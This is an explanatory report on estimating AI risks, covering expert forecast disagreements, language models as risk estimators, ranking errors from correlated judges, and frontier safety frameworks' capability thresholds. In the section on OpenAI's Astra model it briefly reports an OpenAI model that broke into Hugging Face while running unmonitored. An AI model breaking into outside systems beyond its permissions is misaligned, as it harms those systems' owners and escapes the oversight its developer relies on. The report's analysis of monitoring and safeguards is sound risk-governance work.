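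Some of the remaining gap probably comes from how the studies collected and combined the answers. The Delphi study reports means, while the tournament reports medians. If 85 experts say 1% and 15 say 60%, the median is 1% but the mean is about 10%. The mean and median differ most when experts disagree sharply, as Saeri and colleagues found theirs did about the chance of catastrophe. The Delphi survey's format may also have raised its figures. Its experts divided 100 points among five grades, so an expert with no opinion who spread them evenly would have given catastrophe 20%, whereas tournament forecasters gave a probability directly.

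People also disagree when they answer the same question. The tournament's experts thought a catastrophe by 2030 was 35 times more likely than its superforecasters did. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found that definitions explain some of the disagreement about when AI will match humans at most work, but that people with similar training and the same data still reach very different conclusions.

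In the tournament, the correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and views on long-run risk were all close to zero, so accuracy on past questions doesn't settle who is right. The organisers could not score long-run forecasts against outcomes, so they also rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. The people who did this best gave lower risks, for example 0.03% instead of 0.35% among experts. But that group had only five experts, and skill at predicting other people's opinions may have little to do with skill at predicting catastrophes.

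Waiting until 2030 won't help much either. If no catastrophe has killed a tenth of humanity by then, a forecaster who said 0.01% will have given that outcome a probability of 99.99%, and one who said 0.35% will have given it 99.65%. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.003 to 1 in favour of the first forecaster, which is almost no evidence. The Delphi figures are easier to test. If the 18 risks rated at 10% or more were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, so five years without one would count heavily against those ratings. Saeri and colleagues warn that the risks are probably correlated, which would weaken the test.

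If a company uses 21.5% from the Delphi study for one register entry and 0.35% from the tournament for another, the difference between the figures mostly reflects different definitions. Each entry should therefore state the period, the threshold for "catastrophe", and whether the figure is a mean or a median.

### Language models as estimators

Expert panels are slow and expensive. For one model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to give about 50 estimates, then revise them after a discussion. The team therefore tried having a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five different experts, such as a malware analyst.

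Like the misuse example at the start, the ransomware model multiplies attempts, the chance of success at each step and damage, but it splits attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes in a year. Experts estimate the chance of success at each step assuming the attacker has completed the one before.

The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts did.

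Multiplication makes these differences larger. The risk model has three quantities, and if the estimates for all three were 55% lower than the experts', their product would be about one-eleventh of the experts'. Murray and colleagues found that the human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times the language model's. A team that checked only the probabilities would therefore find close agreement but still get a very different expected loss.

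Nobody knows the true values in this risk model, so the language model's estimates may have been closer to them than the experts' were. The experts also made obvious mistakes. One estimated that a factor would be a third as high with AI help as without it, apparently having overlooked the baseline figure. But the language model sometimes estimated less added risk from an AI that could solve harder tasks, which makes no sense because that AI could also solve all the easier ones.

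In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) compared language models' estimates with known answers, using three cybersecurity benchmarks with published success rates for 10 to 23 AI agents. They hid one result at a time and asked five experts simulated by a language model to estimate it from the others. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true rates and an average error of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Using the other agents' average success rate as the estimate gave errors of 12 to 20 points. Most of the accuracy disappeared when Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, so the estimates relied on knowledge about the agents as well as patterns in the numbers.

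The simulated experts' ranges of plausible values were much less reliable than their estimates. The true rate fell inside these ranges only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, the largest deviation came when the hidden agent was better than all the others. A company faces the same situation when it tries to predict what its next model will do.

This test also concerns AI test scores, the first step toward harm. For harm itself, Lorenz and Fritz could only compare language models' estimates with people's. In an earlier study, two human panels had estimated the chance that an attacker with AI help could write working malware, and their answers differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1 differed from the first panel by 5 points and Opus 4.1 by 12.8 points. Both models were closer to that panel than the second human panel was, but this reflects the disagreement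 between the panels as much as the models' performance.

Lorenz and Fritz also reran the ransomware estimates and traced one error to the wording. The instructions listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 among those who do. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two and started from $165,000, although the question was about the payment itself. With clearer wording, GPT-5.1's answers were within 6% of the human median. The same confusion may explain part of the gap that Murray and colleagues found for damage, since both teams used the same ransomware scenario. A risk team can find such errors in a language model's written reasons and rerun the question the same day, whereas a human panel might take months to reconvene.

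Asking one model to play several experts adds little independent judgement. In the ransomware study, answers from different characters played by the same model differed by 2.4 points before discussion and 0.5 points after. Answers from the same character played by different models differed by 4.8 points before discussion and 4.4 after. A team that uses language models should therefore run at least two from different developers and treat the gap between their estimates as a rough sign of the uncertainty.

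People still have an advantage over AI in forecasting real events. In spring 2026, professional human forecasters did better than AI forecasters in a Metaculus tournament where both answered some of the same questions without seeing each other's answers. The evidence supports using language models to fill in the many probabilities in a detailed risk model, while people check the quantities, where disagreement is greatest.

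## How do wrong and correlated estimates distort a ranking?

If estimates for AI risks can be wrong by a factor of several, some entries in any risk register will be in the wrong order. A simple model shows how many. It assumes that each estimate equals the true value multiplied by a random factor, which is as likely to be too high as too low. Multiplying numbers means adding their logarithms, so

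log(estimated expected loss) = log(true expected loss) + likelihood error + severity error

The logarithms are base ten, so an error of 1 means an estimate is off by a factor of ten, and an error of 0.5 means it is off by a factor of about 3.2. Suppose both errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. Then about two thirds of the likelihood estimates will be within a factor of 3.2 of the truth, as will about two thirds of the severity estimates.

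The variances of independent errors add, so each risk has an error variance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and the difference between two risks has an error variance of 1. If one risk has three times the expected loss of the other, the logs of their expected losses differ by log₁₀ 3 = 0.48. The register ranks them in the wrong order when the errors reduce that difference by more than 0.48, which happens 32% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

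| Typical error in each estimate | True losses differ 3 times | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 21% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| Factor of 3.2 | 32% | 16% | 2% |
| Factor of 10 | 41% | 31% | 16% |

With tenfold errors, ranking two risks that differ threefold is only slightly better than tossing a coin.

The squares of the two errors add, so the larger error matters far more. Suppose a team's likelihoods are typically wrong by a factor of 10 and its severities by a factor of 2. It will then put two risks that differ threefold in the wrong order 37% of the time. Halving the likelihood error on the log scale (to a factor of 3.2) lowers this to 28%, while halving the severity error leaves it at 37%. The team would therefore do better to spend its effort on the likelihoods.

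### Why the top entry is usually overstated

An entry can reach the top of a risk register because the risk is large or because its estimate is too high, and usually for both reasons. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper about managers who choose the option with the highest estimated value. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their simplest example, in which three options are all worth zero and each has an unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With ten options, it averages 1.54.

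In the register model, the combined error has a standard deviation of 0.71. If ten risks are equally bad, the top entry is too high by 1.54 × 0.71 = 1.09 on the log scale, or a factor of about 12.

The overstatement at the top of the list is the top entry's estimate minus its true value. The truly largest risk is at least as large as the top entry, so replacing the top entry's true value with the largest true value cannot increase this difference. The top entry has the highest estimate, so replacing its estimate with that of the truly largest risk cannot increase the difference either. The result is the error in one fixed risk's estimate, which averages zero, so the overstatement must average zero or more.

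The top estimate is overstated less when the true values are further apart, though the overstatement shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) recalculates the figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. If the spacing equals one standard deviation of the estimates, the top estimate is on average 0.54 too high, not 0.22 as in the original paper, and the manager picks the best option 73% of the time. At a spacing of two standard deviations, the top estimate is on average 0.21 too high and the manager picks the best option 92% of the time.

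A ranking can be mostly right even when the estimate for its top entry is badly wrong. In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman (2026) similarly says that the curse lies in the optimistic estimate and that the decision may be fine. A team that only needs to know where to start can often ignore the error, but a team that uses the top entry's expected loss to set a safety budget can't. *Valuing Winners* (2026) similarly finds that the best correction for experiments depends on whether the goal is to pick the right option or to estimate its value.

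### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the team knows about the whole group. Suppose the true expected losses in a register vary around a typical (median) entry with a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale, and the error variance is 0.5 as before. One entry has an estimate 100 times the typical one, or 2 on the log scale. The weight on the estimate is

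true variance / (true variance + error variance) = 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 2/3

so the entry's true position is on average 2 × 2/3 = 1.33 orders of magnitude above the typical entry, or about 22 times. This is a credibility weight. It is Bühlmann's formula n / (n + k) with one observation and k = 0.5, the error variance divided by the true variance. *SAGE* (2026), a method for improving the prompts given to language models, applies the same fraction to its own results. In each round it kept the prompt with the largest measured gain, which gave an apparent total gain of 29.4%, and the fraction then shrinks each round's gain according to how noisy the measurement was.

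If every entry has the same error variance, the correction lowers the high estimates without changing their order, but it changes the order when some estimates are much rougher than others. The table shows three invented entries, with losses given as multiples of the typical entry's loss.

| Entry | Estimate | Error variance | Weight on the estimate | Corrected median | Corrected expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
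| New kind of attack, mostly guesswork | 100 | 2 | 0.33 | 4.6 | 27 |
| Data leak with a good record | 50 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 35 | 45 |
| Fault that nobody has studied | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 1 | 5.9 |

The data leak overtakes the attack although its estimate is half as large. The last column differs from the corrected median because a loss ten times above the median adds far more dollars than one ten times below it takes away. The average expected loss in this group is 14 times that of the typical entry, and the correction for expected loss pulls each estimate towards that average. Uncertainty therefore lowers entries with estimates above 14 and raises those below. The unstudied fault ends up at about six times its estimate, so marking down every uncertain entry would move it in the wrong direction.

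The weak point is the true variance, which nobody observes. Ben-Haim asks where these distributions would come from. If the true standard deviation were 0.5, the weight in the first calculation would fall from 0.67 to 0.33, and if it were 2, the weight would rise to 0.89. A team with a calibration record can estimate the true variance, because the variance of the estimates in its register is the sum of the true variance and the error variance. If the estimates have a variance of 1.5 and past forecasts suggest an error variance of 0.5, the true variance is about 1.

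Ben-Haim also offers a test that doesn't need the true variance. The team sets the level of loss that would justify work, then calculates how many standard errors an estimate could be off before the entry fell below that level. If the level is 10 times the typical entry, the estimate could be off by 0.7 standard errors for the attack and 2.2 for the data leak, so the leak again ranks first.

The size of the errors largely determines how bad the curse gets. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) simulates a researcher who ranks 100 possible threats to humanity. True probabilities ten times larger were ten times rarer, and the errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. In the median run, the top threat's estimate was 60,000 times too high. With the error of 0.71 used here, the same set-up gives a factor of about 13. A reply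 in the online discussion *Given the optimizer's cause, how do I optimally pick a cause area?* objects that the simulation assumes almost no threats are truly probable, and that its researcher never updates on evidence. Both objections are fair. The figure of 60,000 also depends on the choice of two orders of magnitude, which titotal based on how widely experts disagree.

### When likelihood and severity are wrong together

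So far the errors have been independent, but they can be correlated in three ways, with different effects on a ranking. One is a correlation between the likelihood and the severity of the same risk. The average of a product is not the product of the averages:

E[L × S] = E[L] × E[S] + Cov(L, S)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if likelihood and severity tend to be high in the same cases. Suppose a company doesn't know whether attackers can reach its payment system through an AI agent. If they can, there is a 10% chance of a $10 million theft this year. If they can't, there is a 1% chance of a $1 million theft. The company thinks the two cases are equally probable.

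True expected loss: ½ × 10% × $10 million + ½ × 1% × $1 million = $505,000

Product of the averages: 5.5% × $5.5 million = $302,500

Swapping the severities makes the two possibilities a 10% chance of losing $1 million and a 1% chance of losing $10 million. The averages are still 5.5% and $5.5 million, and their product is $302,500, but the true expected loss is now $100,000. A register with columns for average likelihood and average severity would rank both risks the same, although the first risk's expected loss is about five times the second's.

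The remedy is to multiply likelihood by severity within each scenario and then average the products. Likewise, if each expert on a panel estimates both, the team should multiply each expert's pair before averaging. The same arithmetic applies to the earlier example of weak companies, which had more incidents and worse ones.

An estimator who finds a harm vivid may overstate both its likelihood and its severity, which makes the ranking less reliable. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance of misordering two risks that differ threefold rises to 35%, from 32% when the errors are uncorrelated. If the correlation is −0.5, the errors partly cancel and the chance falls to 25%.

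### Errors shared across risks

The same error can affect every entry in the register, as when an estimator is too pessimistic about every risk or all the estimates rely on one forecast of how much customers will use the product. If every estimate is five times too high, the ranking is still correct. If half of the error variance in the model is shared across risks, only the other half can change the order, and the chance of misordering two risks that differ threefold falls from 32% to 25%.

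Shared errors also reduce the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the top-ranked option to be overestimated, as Smith and Winkler pointed out. When half the error variance is shared, the top entry among ten equal risks is on average about six times too high, compared with twelve times when the errors are independent.

Shared errors don't cancel when estimates are compared with a fixed threshold. Suppose a company works on every risk it estimates at more than $100,000 a year, and 20 entries are truly at about $33,000. The modeled errors give each entry a 25% chance of crossing the threshold by mistake. About five entries will cross if the errors are independent, but either all 20 or none will cross if the errors are fully shared.

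*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) measured an error of this type. A language model graded 15 models' answers to legal questions from 1 to 5, and people graded a sample without seeing its grades. The language model was stricter by about half a point on average, but it ranked the 15 models much as the people did, with a correlation of 0.88. It judged only 8.8% of the answers useful to a practising lawyer, while the people judged 41.8% useful. A company that used such a grader for incident triage could trust the order of its queue far more than the number of incidents above a cut-off, so it should set the cut-off using a sample that people have graded.

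Errors cancel only if they affect all entries alike. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) analyzes this for companies that use a language model as a judge to compare two versions of a product. The judge's errors only rescale the difference if it is equally accurate on both versions, but they bias the comparison if it is more accurate on one, and testing more tasks doesn't remove that bias. Risk registers have the same problem when an assumption affects only one group of entries. If eight misuse entries rely on the same estimate of how much AI helps attackers, and that estimate is ten times too high, all eight move up together past the refund mistakes and data leaks.

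### Errors shared across estimators

Teams often ask several people or models for the same estimate and average the answers. If *n* estimators have errors of equal variance with an average correlation of *r*, the variance of their average is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be if they were independent. The panel is therefore worth only

effective number of estimators = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

However many estimators are on the panel, the effective number of independent estimates never exceeds 1/r, where r is the correlation between their errors. Errors are correlated when several estimators misjudge the same risk in the same direction. These errors can change the ranking, whereas equal pessimism about every risk cancels out. Correlated errors are also distinct from correlated events, in which a common cause makes several harms happen together.

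*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven companies on whether one sentence follows from another, using 1,000 items each labelled by 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors, *r*, was 0.39. The nine models were therefore equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar models could not raise that above about 2.6. On two other datasets, the nine were equivalent to 2.4 and 2.5 independent judges. By the same measure, the human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8.

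The next table applies Kohli's correlation to the register model. It shows how often a panel of each size would put two risks in the wrong order when their expected losses differ threefold.

| Estimators | Effective number | Misordered, correlation 0.39 | Misordered, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 32% | 32% |
| 3 | 1.7 | 27% | 20% |
| 5 | 2.0 | 25% | 14% |
| 9 | 2.2 | 24% | 8% |
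| No limit | 2.6 | 22% | 0% |

Nobody has measured the correlation for risk estimates, so the third column is only an illustration. But several studies suggest that language models are highly correlated in many kinds of work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

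In the Colombian study, models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority sometimes chose a different answer.

Kohli also found that the panel barely beat its best member on one dataset (72.0% against 71.8%) and lost to it on the other two, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. The comparison is a little unfair to panels because Kohli identified the best judge by looking at the answers, which is another case of the optimizer's curse. The best judge also differed between at least two of the datasets, and a team without labelled data can't know which to choose. A panel is still reasonable protection against choosing a bad judge, though it isn't a way to get an excellent one.

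Asking one model repeatedly is no better. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that eight runs at a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones, and that giving each run a different reasoning strategy did not help in competition mathematics. This fits the earlier finding that one model playing several experts gives answers that agree too much.

### Finding errors that everyone shares

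The effective number describes the average panel error but not how often all the estimators fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) shows that correlations between pairs of models aren't enough to determine how often this happens. On a set of mathematics problems, all 17 models failed on 5.2% of the problems, about 2.5 times the share predicted by a standard statistical model based on those correlations. On a set of 130 graduate-level science questions, at least one of 52 models answered each question correctly. A team has to count joint failures directly, which requires knowing the right answers.

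Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied what a team can learn without the right answers. They consider two models that each judge the same claims, and ask how often both accept a false one. If the models wrongly accept a share p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

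Suppose two models check whether an incident can wait until tomorrow, and each wrongly says yes for 20% of the urgent ones. If their errors are independent, both miss 4% of the urgent incidents. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both miss 8.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 reduces this to 7.2%, while lowering each model's error rate to 15% instead reduces it to 6.1%.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on five datasets. Pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different method of reading the models' judgements, that share rose slightly. Getting a second opinion from another company's model therefore protects less than one might expect.

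Their method detects shared errors without needing the correct answers. It uses pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they share an error. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of what a typical pair of models agreed on was false, and the contradictions alone were enough to prove that at least 2% to 11% was false. On simple factual statements, less than 3% was false.

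A triage team could use the same trick by asking separately whether incident A is more urgent than B and whether B is more urgent than A. But this catches only inconsistent mistakes, so it won't detect an error if both models consistently put the less urgent incident first.

Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector on the models' internal activity to flag false claims that both models had accepted. It ranked a false claim above a true one 82% of the time on familiar data and 64% to 66% of the time on new datasets, where chance is 50%. A probe trained only to tell true claims from false ones reached 90% on familiar data, so a more accurate checker seems to be the best detector.

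### Triage by language models

Scoring software flaws is probably the closest tested task to incident triage. Security teams grade each publicly listed flaw on several scales, including how badly it disrupts the affected system. *From Description to Score* (2025) had six language models grade flaws from their written descriptions. On the disruption scale, all six got the same 28.7% of flaws wrong. If their errors had been independent, each model would have had to be wrong about 81% of the time to produce that overlap. The descriptions may leave out what a grader needs to know, in which case a seventh model reading the same text would fail too.

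Language models also tend to avoid the ends of a scale, as *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. This is a serious problem for severity grades because most of the expected loss is usually in the top grade. If an incident deserves a 5 but every model gives it a 4, it drops down the queue, and the team sees no disagreement between models that would prompt a check.

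Some AI triage already treats agreement between models as a sign that an answer is right. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three language models sort 6,639 incidents into categories of security risk, and treated unanimous answers as reliable. In Kohli's study, unanimous answers from nine judges were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 72% for the panel overall. But nine independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed.

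Escalating difficult cases also helps less when the judges make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested cheap classifiers that pass uncertain cases to a language model, a natural design for a triage queue. When one of the classifiers was confidently wrong, the language models repeated its verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Even with ideally chosen cut-offs, escalation was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge. It still saves money because the language models cost at least 16 times as much as the classifiers.

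Second opinions help when they come from a different kind of estimator. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that a vote among independently trained models can beat specialised scoring models at picking correct answers, and that the decisive condition is low correlation between the models' errors. In *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier based on word counts was only a few points less accurate than a language model at grading software flaws, and the two were wrong on mostly different flaws. A method that always picked the correct grade when either had it would grade 75.8% of the flaws correctly, but nobody has built one. In triage, using different information probably matters more than using different models. Checking the system's logs or calling the affected customer can reveal harm that the incident report did not mention.

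Teams should also have people check some cases where the models agree. Suppose a panel unanimously grades 800 incidents a month as low priority, and 9.1% of those grades are wrong, as in Kohli's study. About 73 incidents are then misplaced, and sending only disagreements to people would catch none of them. Checking 50 random unanimous cases would find four or five on average, with less than a 1% chance of finding none.

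The people checking the models' answers need to grade the incidents themselves before seeing those answers. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) warns that if the people who build a reference set share the models' biases, any estimate of shared error based on that set will be wrong, and nothing will reveal the mistake.

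## How do likelihood and severity enter capability-threshold decisions?

Ranking risks does not settle whether to train or release an AI model, which is a yes-or-no decision. Since 2023, the leading AI developers have published frontier safety frameworks, which describe when a model becomes dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have one.

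Most frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer commits to added safeguards. One such level is the ability to find and exploit software flaws without human help. The alternative is a risk threshold, which sets a maximum acceptable level of likelihood and harm. Developers also judge likelihood and severity when they choose a capability threshold, but they rarely state the likelihood as a number.

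### Thresholds in the current frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds only for capabilities whose risks meet five criteria:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable path from the AI capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests can track the capability.
3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
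4. Net new: nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, without frontier AI.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can prevent it.

Capability thresholds define severity with numbers but require only that the harm be plausible, and even a very improbable path to harm can meet that test. This works like the severity gate in incident triage, with a very high bar. OpenAI's dollar threshold for severity is more than a hundred times the $1 billion in California's SB 53.

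A severity threshold this high excludes smaller harms, however frequent. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025 because its risks did not fit the definition of severe harm, and said it would handle them through other policies. The definition doesn't specify a time period or whether all the deaths must come from one event.

OpenAI's framework sets two thresholds for each tracked area. A model is "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and "Critical" if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before releasing a High model and while developing a Critical one. "Significantly", "meaningful" and "sufficiently" all depend on likelihood, but the framework doesn't put a number on any of them. A group of OpenAI leaders judges each case and advises the company's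 top management.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) similarly identifies capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without additional safeguards. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes its stricter security standard but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with little external accountability.

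Anthropic has moved further from fixed triggers. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first policy, in 2023, required specific safeguards at each capability level and committed the company to pause if it could not provide them in time. The February 2026 rewrite moved away from such hard commitments. Version 3.4, the July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), aims to ensure that the benefits of the company's models to the world exceed their costs. The policy still has thresholds, and Anthropic revised the one for novel chemical and biological weapons in May. But comparing benefits with costs requires at least a rough estimate of expected loss, so this aim depends more on likelihood estimates than a simple trigger does.

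### The first Critical model

OpenAI first had to act on its Critical threshold in August 2026. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. After more tests, it concluded on 1 September that Astra met the threshold, according to *Path to Astra*.

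"Cannot rule out" is a strict standard, because even a small chance that the model has the ability triggers safeguards. In this case, it gave OpenAI 25 more days to prepare than waiting for a firm conclusion would have. The safeguards were burdensome. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The company also paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and put its largest planned training run on hold.

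The episode also showed that a written trigger leaves the developer much discretion. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI should halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. It paused many Astra workloads but continued some training and testing that met its new security requirements. OpenAI also said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level while the rewrite was still under way.

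A capability trigger also fails if the developer underestimates the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company's model that broke into Hugging Face in July was running without monitoring because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do (The Next Web, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

OpenAI now wants structured safety documents before any frontier training run of this kind continues. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, describes the long-term aim as safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Likelihood is hard to avoid in such an argument. If a safety case depends on five independent claims and the developer is 90% sure of each, the developer can be only 59% sure that all five hold. To be 95% sure overall, the developer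 needs to be about 99% sure of each.

### How little the frameworks say about likelihood

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and other industries. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. One main theme of the criteria was risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept, which the assessors wanted stated as a probability and a severity. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining it. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, so an outsider cannot tell whether a company has kept its promise.

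The scores need careful interpretation because the assessors work mostly for SaferAI, a non-profit that also builds quantitative risk models, so their criteria naturally favor numbers. They scored what companies had written down, which may differ from what the companies do, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their frameworks. But the finding on risk tolerance matches the text of OpenAI's framework, which is still the April 2025 version. The finding also matters legally, because vague commitments are hard to break and California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework.

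Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Jackson and colleagues report that signatories must both estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. They add that the code doesn't define these methods and that experts haven't agreed on what they are. The code also accepts scores and matrices, so a company can probably comply without stating any probabilities.

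The code changes which harms companies must assess. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet the code and California's law. It covers harmful manipulation, one of the code's four main risk areas. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework a year earlier.

Other industries set risk thresholds directly. The US aviation regulator requires that failures which would prevent a safe landing happen less than once per billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives this as an example of what AI regulators could do if they had reliable estimates. AI lacks the clear unit of exposure and the small set of known failures that aviation has.

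In their 2024 paper on risk thresholds for frontier AI, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung considered risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. This approach requires a way to estimate how much risk a given capability creates.

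### From ability to expected deaths

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, made one such conversion for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. It models only the scenario in which one person or a very small group deliberately starts an epidemic. The model multiplies the number of people able to do this, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attempt starts an epidemic, and the number of deaths. Righetti drew the inputs from past cases, comparable rare events in other fields, a forecasting survey and expert interviews.

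He then estimated how the inputs would change if AI passed two capability thresholds, one for help with laboratory work and one for help with planning, and nobody added safeguards. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the analysis and gave their own estimates. The table shows the central estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| | Baseline | After AI passes both thresholds |
|---|---|---|
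| Chance of an epidemic in a year, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Chance of an epidemic in a year, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

Both sets of estimates imply that AI would make an epidemic six or seven times as likely. This agreement is weaker evidence than eleven independent estimates would be, because the reviewers were responding to Righetti's analysis.

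The expected deaths, 2,000 without AI help and 14,000 with it, look too low at first. Righetti's central estimate is that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people. Multiplying that by the 0.15% chance without AI help gives 3,750 deaths, and multiplying it by the unrounded 1.05% chance with AI help gives about 26,000. Both totals are just over half of these products.

The gap arises because the totals come from a simulation that draws a value for each uncertain input, multiplies them, repeats this many times and reports the median result. The death toll has a 90% range of 100,000 to 10 million, so it could plausibly be 25 times lower than the central value but only 4 times higher. Low draws therefore reduce the product by a larger factor than high draws increase it, and the median of the products is below the product of the central values. Both totals fall short by the same proportion because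 both columns use the same toll estimate.

The median is also far below the expected loss, which is the mean, because the range is so skewed. If Righetti's 14,000 is the middle of a bell curve on the log scale, with a 90% range as wide as the one he reports, the mean is about 58,000 deaths a year. The same calculation raises the baseline from 2,000 to about 8,000. Comparisons with other expected losses should use the means.

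### Can an expected loss count as "severe harm"?

Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths a year at about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million a death. He concludes that AI at this level would meet the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's framework, which he gives as $100 billion. OpenAI's wording is "hundreds of billions", so his dollar figure falls somewhat short, although 12,000 deaths clearly counts as "thousands".

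The larger problem is that the comparison mixes two kinds of quantity. OpenAI's definition most naturally describes how bad a harm is if it happens, while 12,000 deaths a year is an expected loss, a small chance of an epidemic multiplied by a very large toll. Applying the definition to expected losses gives strange results. The baseline of 2,000 expected deaths could already count as "thousands", so the world would meet the definition before AI made any difference. An attack that would kill 5,000 people but has a 1% chance of happening in a year would not count, because its expected loss is 50 deaths.

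An epidemic that kills 2.5 million people is severe harm with or without AI. In Righetti's scenario, AI mostly changes the epidemic's annual likelihood, which rises by about 0.9 percentage points. Under OpenAI's framework, the question is therefore whether that rise is a "significant" increase in the risk, and the framework doesn't define how large a significant increase is. Most people would probably call a sevenfold increase significant when millions of lives are at stake, so Righetti's conclusion that AI at this level would need safeguards seems right, even though the comparison he uses to support it is flawed.

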